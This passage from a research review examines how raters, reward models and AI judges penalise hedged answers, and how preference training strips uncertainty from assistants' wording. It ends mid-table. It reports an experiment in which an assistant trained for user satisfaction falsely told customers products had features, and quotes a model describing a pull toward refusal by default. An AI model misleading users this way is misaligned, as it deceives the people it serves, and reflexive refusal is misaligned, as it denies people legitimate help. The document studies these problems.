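For every ten cautious texts in which the researchers found a factual error, crowdworkers marked about six. For every ten such assertive texts, they marked about one. The crowdworkers rated the cautious texts as the least accurate, while the researchers found them the most accurate. The cautious texts were often shorter, which left less room for mistakes. The crowdworkers had instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only £0.60 per pair of texts, which gave them little reason to spend long checking.

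Another check in the study suggests how this happens. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that answered a different request. The crowdworkers marked these texts as less factual, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. A poor overall impression apparently made them doubt the facts more, and a confident tone may have the opposite effect.

The experiment is weaker evidence on whether people dislike hedges themselves. Cautious texts received the lowest quality ratings, and across all the texts, perceived assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. One model, asked how to make sloe gin, replied that it didn't know much about that and briefly explained how to make regular gin instead. A reader could give this answer a low score without minding its uncertain tone. Hosking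 and colleagues point out that the causation could also run the other way, if better quality makes an answer sound more assertive.

### An audit that accounts for correctness

In ordinary preference data, raters may reject hedged answers because they are less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to express certainty or doubt, 32% of the answers with hedges were correct, compared with 53% of those with certainty markers. Raters who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject hedged answers more often.

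An invented audit shows how much this can matter. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 pairs, each with one hedged and one plain answer, and checks every answer for correctness. In 600 pairs the two answers are equally correct. In the other 400 the hedged answer is worse. If p is the share of n pairs that the hedged answer wins, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

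| Pairs | Hedged answer wins | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 430 of 1,000 | 43.0% | 39.9–46.1% |
| Equally correct | 288 of 600 | 48.0% | 44.0–52.0% |
| Hedged answer worse | 142 of 400 | 35.5% | 30.8–40.2% |

Most of the raters' apparent dislike of hedges may be a dislike of worse answers. The whole interval in the first row is below 50%, but the interval for pairs whose answers are equally correct includes 50%.

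However, the audit doesn't show that raters are neutral about hedges. The interval for equally correct pairs also includes 45.5%, the larger of the two possible readings of Zhou and colleagues' comparison with plain texts. If the true win rate were 48%, an audit would need about 4,900 equally correct pairs to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The intervals are calculated as if the choices were independent. If a few raters made most of them, or many pairs came from the same question, the real uncertainty would be larger. Resampling whole raters or questions, instead of single pairs, would give a more realistic interval.

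Preference training could discourage hedging even if the raters were neutral. In the Bradley–Terry model, the 43% win rate corresponds to a penalty of 0.28 for hedged answers, and the 48% rate to a penalty of 0.08. A reward model that can detect hedging but not correctness would learn roughly the larger penalty and apply it even to correct hedged answers. Researchers can test directly how real reward models score hedged answers.

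The audit also shows why correcting the data is risky. Zhou and colleagues suggest that swapping the labels on some pairs might reduce overconfidence, but warn that it could introduce new biases. To raise the hedged answers' win rate to 50%, a developer would have to swap 70 of the 570 pairs they lost. If the developer picked those pairs at random, about 32 of the swaps would label a worse answer as the better one. Swapping only equally correct pairs avoids this, but 12 swaps would bring that group to 50%, and any more would make hedged answers win most of its pairs.

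### Do raters prefer confident errors?

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes a much stronger claim than the data so far support. It argues that preference training makes models indifferent to truth, partly because raters choosing between a hedged but accurate answer and a confident but slightly wrong one "often select the latter". The paper is a philosophical argument and has no rater data of its own. For its claim about raters, it cites a 2020 paper by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues on training models to summarize text.

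DeVilling also mentions a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to patients over doctors', but notes that the study didn't separately assess accuracy. The study therefore can't show that evaluators preferred errors. Testing the claim requires pairs in which the researcher knows that the confident answer is wrong and the hedged one right. None of the dataset studies above isolates such pairs.

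Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun is yellow when seen from space, taking about half from existing sources and generating the rest with GPT-4. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, then chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception and an answer that corrected it and explained why. They generally preferred the truthful answer, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. This counts against the idea that raters generally prefer confident errors. It is only indirect evidence about hedging, because the truthful answers explained the facts instead of expressing doubt about them.

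DeVilling's claim could still be true in a weaker sense, because raters miss many errors. Suppose they overlook nine in ten errors in confident answers, as Hosking and colleagues' figures roughly suggest, reject every error they notice, and otherwise choose the unhedged answer 54.5% of the time. They would then choose the confident error about 49% of the time (0.9 × 54.5%). That is still often, even though these raters dislike hedges only slightly and never knowingly choose an error.

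The numbers come from different tasks, so 49% is an illustration, not an estimate. The confident error would still win 45% of the time if the same raters had no dislike of hedges, but only 27% of the time if they kept that dislike and noticed half of the errors. Under these assumptions, giving raters the time and tools to check facts would help far more than persuading them to accept hedges.

### A better test

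A better experiment would write the answers specially, so that the researcher controls both the marker and the correctness. For the question about Mauritania's capital, where Nouadhibou is a plausible wrong answer, it could include four kinds of pair:

| Plain answer | Hedged or alternative answer | What the choice measures |
|---|---|---|
| The capital is Nouakchott | I think it's Nouakchott | the cost of hedging a correct answer |
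| The capital is Nouadhibou | I think it's Nouadhibou | the value of hedging a wrong answer |
| The capital is Nouadhibou | The capital is Nouakchott | how often an error wins when neither answer is hedged |
| The capital is Nouadhibou | I think it's Nouakchott | how often a confident error beats a hedged correct answer |

The last row tests DeVilling's claim only when compared with the row above it. If Nouadhibou wins 40% of the time against the plain correct answer and 45% against the hedged one, most of its wins come from raters who don't know the capital, and the hedge adds 5 percentage points.

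Ideally, raters would prefer the plain version of a correct answer and the hedged version of a wrong one, so a low win rate in the top row isn't necessarily a problem. If hedged answers won 40% of the correct pairs and 60% of the wrong ones, they would win 50% overall in a balanced sample, and a simple count would show no effect. Yet a model trained on these choices would learn something useful about when to hedge. If hedged answers won 45% of the time in both cases, the model would only learn to hedge less. The most informative number is therefore the difference between the two win rates, which researchers can calculate only if they record whether the answers are correct.

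The two versions should also be about equally long, because Hosking and colleagues found that people tend to prefer longer texts until repetition becomes a problem. For example, "The capital is Nouakchott" and "I think it's Nouakchott" both have four words. The researcher should randomize which answer comes first and use several hedges, since "I'm not sure, maybe it's" expresses far more doubt than "I think". Letting half of the raters look up the answer would also help. If hedged correct answers do better in that half, the problem is largely that raters can't spot errors.

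When raters compare two answers that differ only in "I think", they will pay more attention to those words than they would in ordinary work, and they may guess what the study is about. To check for this, the researcher could show other raters just one version of each answer, mixed in with unrelated answers, and ask for a score from 1 to 5. This takes more raters because people use such scales differently. If raters penalize the hedge about equally in both formats, the result is more likely to apply to the raters who produce real preference data.

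## Testing reward models and AI judges for a bias against hedges

A reward model's scores may not match the preferences of the raters whose choices it learned from. The model can exaggerate a slight dislike of hedges, fail to learn it because so few answers contain hedges, or learn a preference that the raters never had. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) shows how a preference can arise by accident. The paper is about reward models that learn to favor harmful answers, but in its control data, the chosen answers contained more hedges than the rejected ones. After a reward model was trained on these data, the correlation between the difference in two answers' scores and the difference in their hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

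Counting hedges in the data therefore cannot replace testing the reward model itself. The basic test compares the scores the model gives to two answers that differ only in a marker of certainty or doubt.

### An early test with unfinished answers

Zhou and colleagues tested the reward model that OpenAssistant had trained on the four datasets in which they had counted hedges. They paired questions about the capitals of various countries with responses that contained only an opening, such as "I think it's", and no city. Across 183 question–response pairs and 30 phrases, the reward model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, openings with certainty markers 0.82 and openings with hedges −1.86.

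In the Bradley–Terry model, a score lead of 5.88 gives the plain opening a 99.7% chance of being preferred, but people chose plain texts over hedged ones at most 54.5% of the time. The reward model also scored certainty markers far below plain openings, although people in the same study were about equally willing to rely on either.

The model appears to greatly exaggerate the raters' preference, but it was scoring odd answers that stopped before naming a city. The effect was much smaller in a later test of the same model with complete sentences.

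### Ranking four kinds of answer

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran that later test. They argue that a reward model capable of a task should rank answers in this order:

right ≥ right but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

If a prompt asks for the capital of Mauritania, "The answer is Nouakchott" should score highest and "The answer is Nouadhibou" lowest. The versions that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" should score in between, with Nouakchott above Nouadhibou.

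They tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions from four sets, covering grade-school math, academic subjects, general knowledge and mixed reasoning tasks. Three of the models are from the Skywork family, including the one that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time. The other two are a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the older OpenAssistant model. The first two columns of figures below are simple averages over the four sets.

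| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| OpenAssistant | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |

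In a sound reward model, the percentages in both columns would be well above 50%. All five models usually gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated without a hedge. Hedging the right answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the hedged right answer scored below an unhedged wrong one more often than above it.

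The averages combine subjects with very different results. On the general-knowledge questions, the AllenAI model correctly scored hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones 63% of the time. On the math questions, it did so only 6% of the time. A developer who tested this model on one subject could reach the wrong conclusion about another.

OpenAssistant had little accuracy to lose. In a separate test on math problems, it picked the right answer over a wrong one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, so its smaller loss isn't a sign of quality. When it ranked the answers correctly, it scored the plain right answer above the hedged version 64% to 79% of the time, depending on the question set. That is a clear preference, but far below the 99.7% rate for unfinished answers.

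The test uses a single, fairly strong hedge, so the results may not apply to milder hedges such as "probably". The hedge also adds seven words, and Fein and colleagues found elsewhere in the paper that the newer models penalize longer answers to math problems. Comparing the hedge with a neutral opening of the same length would show how much of the penalty is for doubt rather than length.

### Removing the hedge from the model's calculations

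Fein and colleagues also tried to repair the models without retraining them. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its last part, the reward head, converts the list into a score. The repair changes the list before it reaches the reward head:

1. Write hedged and direct versions of the same answers, run them through the reward model, and record the activations at the last token.
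2. Average the activations for the hedged answers and for the direct ones, then subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction that represents hedging. Scale it to length 1 and call it p.
3. For any new answer with activations h, measure how far h extends along p and subtract that part, giving h − (p·h)p.
4. Let the reward head score what remains.

For example, suppose there are only two activations and the hedging direction p is (0.6, 0.8). A plain answer has activations (2, 1), and its hedged version has (2.6, 1.8). If the reward head subtracts twice the second number from the first, the plain answer scores 0 and the hedged one scores −1. Removing the hedging direction changes both answers' activations to (0.8, −0.6), so both score 2.

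A hedge doesn't change the activations in exactly the same way in every answer, and the projection removes only the average change, so a repaired model can still score a hedge differently on different answers. The table below shows how often each model scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged version, again averaged over the four question sets. A model "knew the answer" if it had ranked the plain answers correctly.

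| Reward model | Knew the answer: before → after repair | Didn't know: before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 98% → 65% | 94% → 39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 97% → 68% | 92% → 48% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 99% → 63% | 91% → 39% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 95% → 72% | 74% → 33% |
| OpenAssistant | 70% → 59% | 54% → 40% |

Before the repair, the Skywork models penalized hedges almost regardless of whether they ranked the answers correctly. Afterward, all five models tended to favor the plain version of answers they ranked correctly and the hedged version of answers they ranked incorrectly. The two exceptions among the 20 combinations were both on math, where Skywork-Qwen-8B still favored the plain version of incorrectly ranked answers 61% of the time and Skywork-Llama-8B 51%. The average loss of accuracy from hedging the right answer shrank to between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

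The repaired scores depend on what the reward model has learned, which may differ from what the language model in training has learned. If the reward model has learned that Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania, it will tend to score a plain "Nouakchott" above a hedged answer, even when the language model was guessing.

#### Checking that quality holds

On RewardBench2, which tests whether reward models pick the best of several answers, average accuracy was 70.1% before and after the repair. No model lost more than 2.2 points. For 257 cases in which the repair changed the preferred answer, Fein and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate from 1 to 10 how much uncertainty each answer expressed. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the old ones. The repair therefore had some effect on ordinary answers that didn't use the test's hedge.

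Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In another test, adapted from work by Leng and colleagues on reward models that favor high numerical confidence, each answer ended with a label of low, medium or high confidence. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, a full-strength projection raised the correlation between the label the model preferred and whether it had answered correctly from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the same projection lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, and a half-strength projection left it unchanged.

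Steady benchmark accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, according to Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can tell a successful repair from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, because training leads the language model to write different answers from those in the test. In one experiment they used Skywork-Llama-8B to train a small Llama model and subtracted a penalty for length. At the highest penalty:

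- average answers shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended
- average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84
- accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%
- accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change

The same training without the length penalty did not change confidence or accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues expected something like this, since penalizing length discourages hedging. A developer who shortens a chatbot's answers may therefore unintentionally make it sound more certain.

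The hedge repair could have side effects, and neither paper reports training a language model with it. One possible side effect is a smaller gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the average gap on RewardBench2 shrank from 10.7 to 7.6, although accuracy rose slightly. Rankings don't depend on the size of the gap, but smaller gaps will change the language model less in training unless developers also relax the penalty for drift.

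### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, to produce preference data and to compare finished systems. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EMBER, a test of whether markers of certainty or doubt change a judge's verdict when the content stays the same.

The first part has 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the chatbot's answer, and labels the chatbot's answer right or wrong. The second part has 823 instructions, each with a right and a wrong response but no reference answer, and the judge must pick the right response. GPT-4o added hedges and certainty markers to the texts. These came from the 20 most common of each type in Zhou and colleagues' collection, and the researchers checked the results by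 hand.

| Judge | Accepts GPT-4's right answers: plain → hedged | Picks the right response: both plain → only the right one hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 77.0% → 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 88.5% → 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 77.3% → 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% → 88.5% | 92.9% → 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 93.3% → 88.3% |

The figures above for GPT-4 Turbo show the usual pattern, and they match the average of Lee and colleagues' separate results for the two sources of questions. Lee and colleagues describe this judge as an exception that accepted more right answers when they were hedged, but their main table apparently swaps its results for right and wrong answers.

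Certainty markers also lowered most judges' accuracy, but by less than hedges did. GPT-4o picked the right response 90.9% of the time when only that response had a certainty marker. The judges favored plain statements most, then statements with certainty markers, then hedged statements, the same order as in the human choices and the OpenAssistant scores.

People did much better at the first task. Nine annotators, in three groups, judged 100 answers against the reference. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain answers and those with certainty markers, and 87.0% for hedged ones. This is consistent with the evidence that raters slightly dislike hedges, because checking an answer against a key is a different task from choosing the answer one likes better.

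Some of the hedges may exaggerate the effect. About a fifth of those added were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" or "seems unlikely". The first two resemble refusals, and "It seems unlikely that the capital is Nouakchott" means the capital is probably somewhere else. A judge that rejects such an answer isn't necessarily biased against doubt. Separate results for each hedge would show whether "I'm not sure" has as large an effect.

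The effect can be large enough to reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time when neither used markers. After Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, they won only 22.8% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is a penalty of about 1.6 for hedging, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 in the human preference data. A chatbot that began to admit doubt could fall in an automatic ranking even if its answers were just as good.

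Warning the judges that markers might be deceptive reduced the effect, as did asking them to reason before deciding, but neither removed it. Larger judges were generally less affected. All five judges are now old, but newer ones still need testing because GPT-4o did poorly on hedged right answers.

#### Vague answers and written rules

A reward model or AI judge that penalizes "I'm not sure" may still reward vague answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared human choices with those of four reward models and several AI judges, and found that the models favored vague statements more than people did. Training with such a model could teach a language model to replace "I think the capital is Nouakchott" with a vague statement about Mauritania's complex history. A test for bias against hedges should therefore include vague answers too.

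Developers can also give a judge explicit rules. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a five-point scale for honesty that treats an answer with no marker as confident. An entirely wrong answer gets 1 if it is confident and 2 if it is unconfident, while "I don't know" gets 3. These rules put wrong answers in the order that Fein and colleagues recommend. But a judge can apply them only if it can tell which answers are wrong, and the EMBER results show that clearly instructing a judge to assess correctness doesn't stop hedges from affecting its verdict.

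### How much should a hedge cost?

One objection to these tests is that a hedged right answer is worse than a plain one, since the reader may have to check it. The recommended ranking already puts the plain right answer first, so the 98% in the repair table isn't in itself evidence of bias. The better evidence is that reward models also penalize hedges on wrong answers, and often score a hedged right answer below a plain wrong one.

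Zhou and colleagues found that hedged answers also tend to be less accurate, so a judge that can't check an answer has some reason to count hedging against it. This could justify some of the drop in EMBER's second part, where judges had no reference answer, but not the drop in the first part, where they had one.

How large the penalty may be depends on what happens to wrong answers. Let c be the reward a right answer loses when hedged, and b the reward a wrong answer gains. If a language model has a probability p of being right, hedging changes its expected reward by

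(1 − p) × b − p × c

When b and c are both positive, hedging pays if p is less than b / (b + c). Three invented reward models show what this means:

| Reward model | Right | Right, hedged | Wrong, hedged | Wrong | c | b | Hedging pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.7 | −0.3 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | below 70% |
| B | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −2.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | below 70% |
| C | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | −1.5 | never |

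Model B deducts four times as much as model A for hedging a right answer, but under both, hedging raises the expected score below the same level of confidence. Model C's penalty is only slightly larger than B's, but it applies to wrong answers as well, so a language model trained with it would score highest by never hedging. The ranking also requires that b and c together not exceed the gap between the scores of a plain right answer and a plain wrong one, because otherwise a hedged wrong answer would outscore a hedged right one.

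The same algebra applies to the projection. If the reward head is a weighted sum of activations, removing the average hedging direction makes the average effect of a hedge exactly zero on the answers used to find that direction. Suppose 70% of those answers are right. Then 0.7 × c must equal 0.3 × b, where c is the average reward a hedge loses on a right answer and b is the average reward it gains on a wrong one. If both are positive, hedging raises the expected reward when confidence is below 70%. A developer could therefore set the threshold by choosing the mix of right and wrong answers. This prediction is about averages and would need testing in training.

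It also assumes that the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A reward model that can't will reward either constant hedging or no hedging, and removing the penalty for hedges would only make it score the two equally.

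## Tracing the change from base model to finished assistant

If a reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, training will make the language model hedge less. Under some simplifying assumptions, a short formula gives the size of the change, and it implies that a slight preference among raters for unhedged answers could remove most of a model's hedges. It is harder to show that this has happened in real assistants, because earlier training stages and developers' rules also affect how often a model hedges.

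### From a reward gap to a change in wording

Suppose a model has settled on an answer and can word it in only two ways, hedged or plain. Let h₀ be the share of answers it hedges before training and h the share afterward. Let g be the reward of the hedged wording minus the reward of the plain one. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift looks for the h that maximizes

h × g − β × [h × ln(h / h₀) + (1 − h) × ln((1 − h) / (1 − h₀))]

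The first term is the reward that hedging gains or loses. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if training changes nothing, and β sets the price of each unit of drift. At the maximum the derivative with respect to h is zero, which gives

g = β × [ln(h / (1 − h)) − ln(h₀ / (1 − h₀))]

Since h / (1 − h) is the odds of a hedge, this rearranges to

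new odds = old odds × e^(g/β)

DPO has the same target, because its derivation starts from this result.

In the invented audit, the win rate of 43% gives a g of about −0.28. With β = 0.1, a common setting in DPO, the odds of a hedge fall to about 6% of their former value. Dividing g by 0.1 is equivalent to raising the raters' odds (43 to 57) to the tenth power, or applying the same mild preference ten times.

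Now suppose the starting model hedges 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The table shows where it ends up, along with the results for weaker preferences and larger values of β:

| Hedged answers win | β | Odds multiplied by | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | – | 40% | 10% |
| 43% | 0.1 | 0.06 | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| 43% | 0.3 | 0.39 | 20.7% | 4.2% |
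| 43% | 1 | 0.75 | 33.5% | 7.7% |
| 48% | 0.1 | 0.45 | 23.0% | 4.8% |

The few hedges that remain after training are still informative. If half of the model's answers are wrong, 80% of its hedged answers are wrong before training and 85% afterward (with a 43% win rate and β = 0.1). But the share of plain answers that are wrong rises from 40% to 49%, close to the 50% for all answers, so the absence of a hedge becomes barely informative. After training, 96% of the wrong answers are plain.

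The last row uses the win rate from pairs whose answers were equally correct. If a reward model could distinguish doubt from error, it would learn only that smaller penalty, and the language model would hedge six times as many of its wrong answers as it does with the 43% rate.

Other wording habits may have arisen similarly. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested words that models overuse, probably because of human feedback. People preferred texts with more of these words by only 52.4% to 47.6%. With β = 0.1, the formula turns that margin into a 2.6-fold increase in odds. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), discussing phrases like "not X but Y", also warns that training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit.

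#### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the end point of perfect training, and real training usually stops sooner. Llama-3-70B, as a judge, penalized hedges by about 1.6. At β = 0.1, that penalty would divide the odds of a hedge by nearly nine million, which no training run is likely to achieve.

DPO can also make the reward gap between two answers too large. If 100 raters compare the same two answers and split 57 to 43, the best-fitting gap is finite. But most preference datasets contain each pair only once, with a single winner. The loss for such a pair is 0.31 when the gap in the winner's favor is 1, 0.05 when it is 3 and 0.007 when it is 5, so a larger gap always lowers the loss. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) identify this unlimited growth as a cause of overconfidence.

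The calculation also assumes that every hedge carries the same penalty, that the reward model has learned exactly the raters' average preference, and that training changes only the wording. In practice, a model may also change its answer, refuse, or replace "I think" with something vaguer. The reward gap can also differ between right and wrong answers, and training then changes both how many hedges remain and how informative they are.

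### Early comparisons of training stages

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues compared three OpenAI models: davinci, a base model; text-davinci-002, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning; and text-davinci-003, which had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also compared base and chat versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. The models without human-feedback training used more hedges than certainty markers, while the models with it did the opposite. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the preference for certainty markers comes from human-feedback training.

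This fits the formula, but the comparison leaves room for other causes:

- OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a newer base model than davinci, so the step between them changed the pretraining as well.
- The LLaMA-2 comparison skips the intermediate stage and can't separate instruction tuning from human feedback.
- Most of the prompts asked for markers. A base model continues text and may not follow the request, so its hedges may have a different origin from an assistant's.
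- Answers could run to 400 tokens, with no signal to stop. A base model often carries on past its answer, perhaps into another question, which gives it more chances to produce a marker.
- The search patterns came from the writing of finished assistants and may work less well on base models.
- The models weren't equally accurate, and a model that knows less has more reason to hedge.

Raters in the same study slightly preferred plain texts to those with certainty markers, so their choices don't explain why the trained models would favor such markers. Training may have suppressed hedges far more than certainty markers, so that when a prompt required one or the other, the model used a certainty marker.

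The same researchers also tested nine finished assistants with 49 prompts: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, text-davinci-003, three sizes of LLaMA-2 chat and three versions of Claude. Only one prompt asked for neither reasoning nor markers of certainty or doubt. The share of answers to that prompt that contained a marker was 5% according to the paper's text, but 0% according to its table. Asking the models to explain their reasoning raised the share to 16%, and asking for markers raised it to 65%.

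Across all prompts except the plain one, 20% of answers had a certainty marker and 14% had a hedge. Six of the nine models used significantly more certainty markers than hedges, but LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, both small models, did the reverse, and Claude 2 was more balanced. Preference training evidently didn't give every assistant the same balance of certainty and doubt. Developers have long since replaced all nine models, so the survey is now a historical baseline.

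### What else could change the wording

Some of the base models' hedging may have come from imitating internet forums. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) found in *Navigating the Grey Area* that, on question-and-answer websites in a popular pretraining dataset, expressions of uncertainty tend to occur in answers and expressions of certainty in questions. The person asking might write "I'm sure I installed it correctly", and the person answering "I think it's a driver problem". A base model given a question to answer will then tend to hedge because forum answers do.

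The researchers also tested whether such phrases affect a model's accuracy. When they began GPT-3's answers to trivia questions with one of 50 phrases, it was right 47% of the time on average after a hedge and 40% after a certainty marker. On one dataset, accuracy was 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's" and 42% after "I'm certain it's". They suggest the forum pattern as a possible explanation. The hedges in this test can't have reported the model's own doubt, since the researchers had written them. If forum style explains much of a base model's hedging, any later training stage that makes the model sound less like a forum will remove hedges, even if nobody objects to doubt.

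Instruction tuning is an obvious candidate for the source of the change. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets. Certainty markers outnumbered hedges in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. But neutral or ambiguous markers were the largest group in every dataset except Aya, so the balance depends heavily on how one classifies them. They also found a moderate correlation between how often markers occur in various collections of text and how often six commercial models use them (Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was between 0.33 and 0.53). Imitation would produce such a correlation, although Ulmer and colleagues couldn't confirm that the models had trained on those collections.

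The role a model is asked to play also affects how it expresses confidence. When Ulmer and colleagues asked trivia questions in a neutral setting, most of the models expressed confidence only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. When a model played a citizen speaking to a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms. Researchers comparing training stages could therefore mistake the effect of a different system prompt for an effect of training.

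#### Disclaimers and refusals

Safety training has the opposite effect, because developers teach models to add warnings to medical or legal answers and to decline some requests. An assistant may then write "I'm not a doctor, and you may want to consult one" before a dosage it can state reliably. A count of hedging words would rise, even though the model's factual answers could be plainer than before.

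Refusals complicate the count further. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) examined OLMo 3 Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, at successive stages of training. After DPO, the model made more claims supported by the evidence than it had after instruction tuning, but it also refused more often. If a model declines questions it would once have answered with "I'm not sure, but", its hedging rate falls even though it expresses no less doubt. Researchers should count refusals separately and check how the earlier model responded to the same questions.

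#### Written rules

Developers also write down how they want models to express uncertainty. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version of the company's rules, lists "Express uncertainty" among the defaults that users and developers can override. OpenAI acknowledged in a later version, the *Model Spec* (2025), that its production models did not yet fully reflect the rules. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update that August added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning.

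In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's comparable document, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude models to acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. They treat needless caveats as a fault. They also write that the document plays "a crucial role in our training process", so it may be a cause of the models' wording as well as a description of it.

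Rules can enter preference data through the judge. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* describes two open datasets judged by language models. GPT-4 rated the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o rated the 270,000 pairs in the Tülu 3 mixture. Both judges scored honesty, which UltraFeedback defines partly as expressing uncertainty about the problem. A judge that followed this definition would give some hedges a positive reward, and the formula would then predict more hedging. But AI judges can mark down correct answers that are hedged, so the sign of the gap in such data needs to be measured.

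Some models may now hedge too much. One of the few pieces of evidence is a comment by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, that describes "something like an internal pull toward hedging and refusal as a default". A web page also titled *Claude's Constitution* quotes the comment. A model's description of itself is not a measurement, and this one doesn't distinguish doubt about facts from caution about requests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a suite that OpenAI uses to test its models against its rules. Such a test can show whether a finished model follows a rule, but to find which training stage is responsible, researchers would have to run the same test at each stage.

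Comparing assistants with people has the same limitation. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that people trying to persuade quiz-takers used hedges about 40% more often than language models given the same task. Any of the causes above could explain the difference, and people's hedging is not necessarily the right standard.

### Newer evidence from open models

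*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the closest thing to a direct test, compared Llama-3-8B before and after a single round of reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The model played a shopping assistant with a table of product features, while the customer could see only the price. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted, and another language model classified what the assistant claimed.

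| What the table showed | Assistant called the feature unknown | Assistant said the product had it | Odds of "unknown" against "has it" multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| product has the feature | 8.8% → 1.0% | 87.5% → 97.8% | 0.10 |
| no information | 62.3% → 9.7% | 20.9% → 84.5% | 0.04 |
| product lacks the feature | 26.3% → 6.3% | 11.8% → 67.9% | 0.04 |

The last column applies the formula to their results. A single reward gap would multiply the odds by the same number in every row, and the actual numbers are at least similar in size. If β had been 0.1, a factor of 0.04 would require raters to prefer the positive claim by only about 58% to 42%. The true β may have been different, but the size of the change alone doesn't imply that raters strongly disliked admissions of ignorance.

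Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the facts, but not much more confused about them. "Weasel words", vague qualifiers such as "may help in some cases", became 26.8% more frequent. So the assistant admitted ignorance much less and qualified its claims more, and a count that combined the two could have shown little change. The figure for weasel words is less reliable than the others, because people who labeled such text agreed only slightly.

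Unlike the GPT-3 comparison, this experiment holds the model, the questions and the available facts fixed. But the assistant earns approval for a sale before the customer discovers what the product lacks, so its training rewards hiding doubt unusually strongly. General-purpose preference data may have a weaker or different effect.

#### Changes in the model's own confidence

A model could also hedge less because it has become more confident internally. Huang and colleagues asked five pairs of base and finished models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. These near-certain errors were between 10 and 35 times as common in the finished models. Mistral-7B's count rose from 97 to 1,366. The finished models were also 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate, but that drop is far too small to explain the increase. When the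 researchers sampled the near-certain errors again, 68.4% repeated the same wrong name each time. Adding "I'm not sure" to such answers would rightly signal doubt about their accuracy but would misrepresent how consistently the model gives them.

In another comparison, Huang and colleagues tested how much of this came from the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as a user's request. They also gave finished models the same bare prompts as the base models:

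| Model | Base model | Finished model, bare prompt | Finished model, chat template | Share of the increase left without the template |
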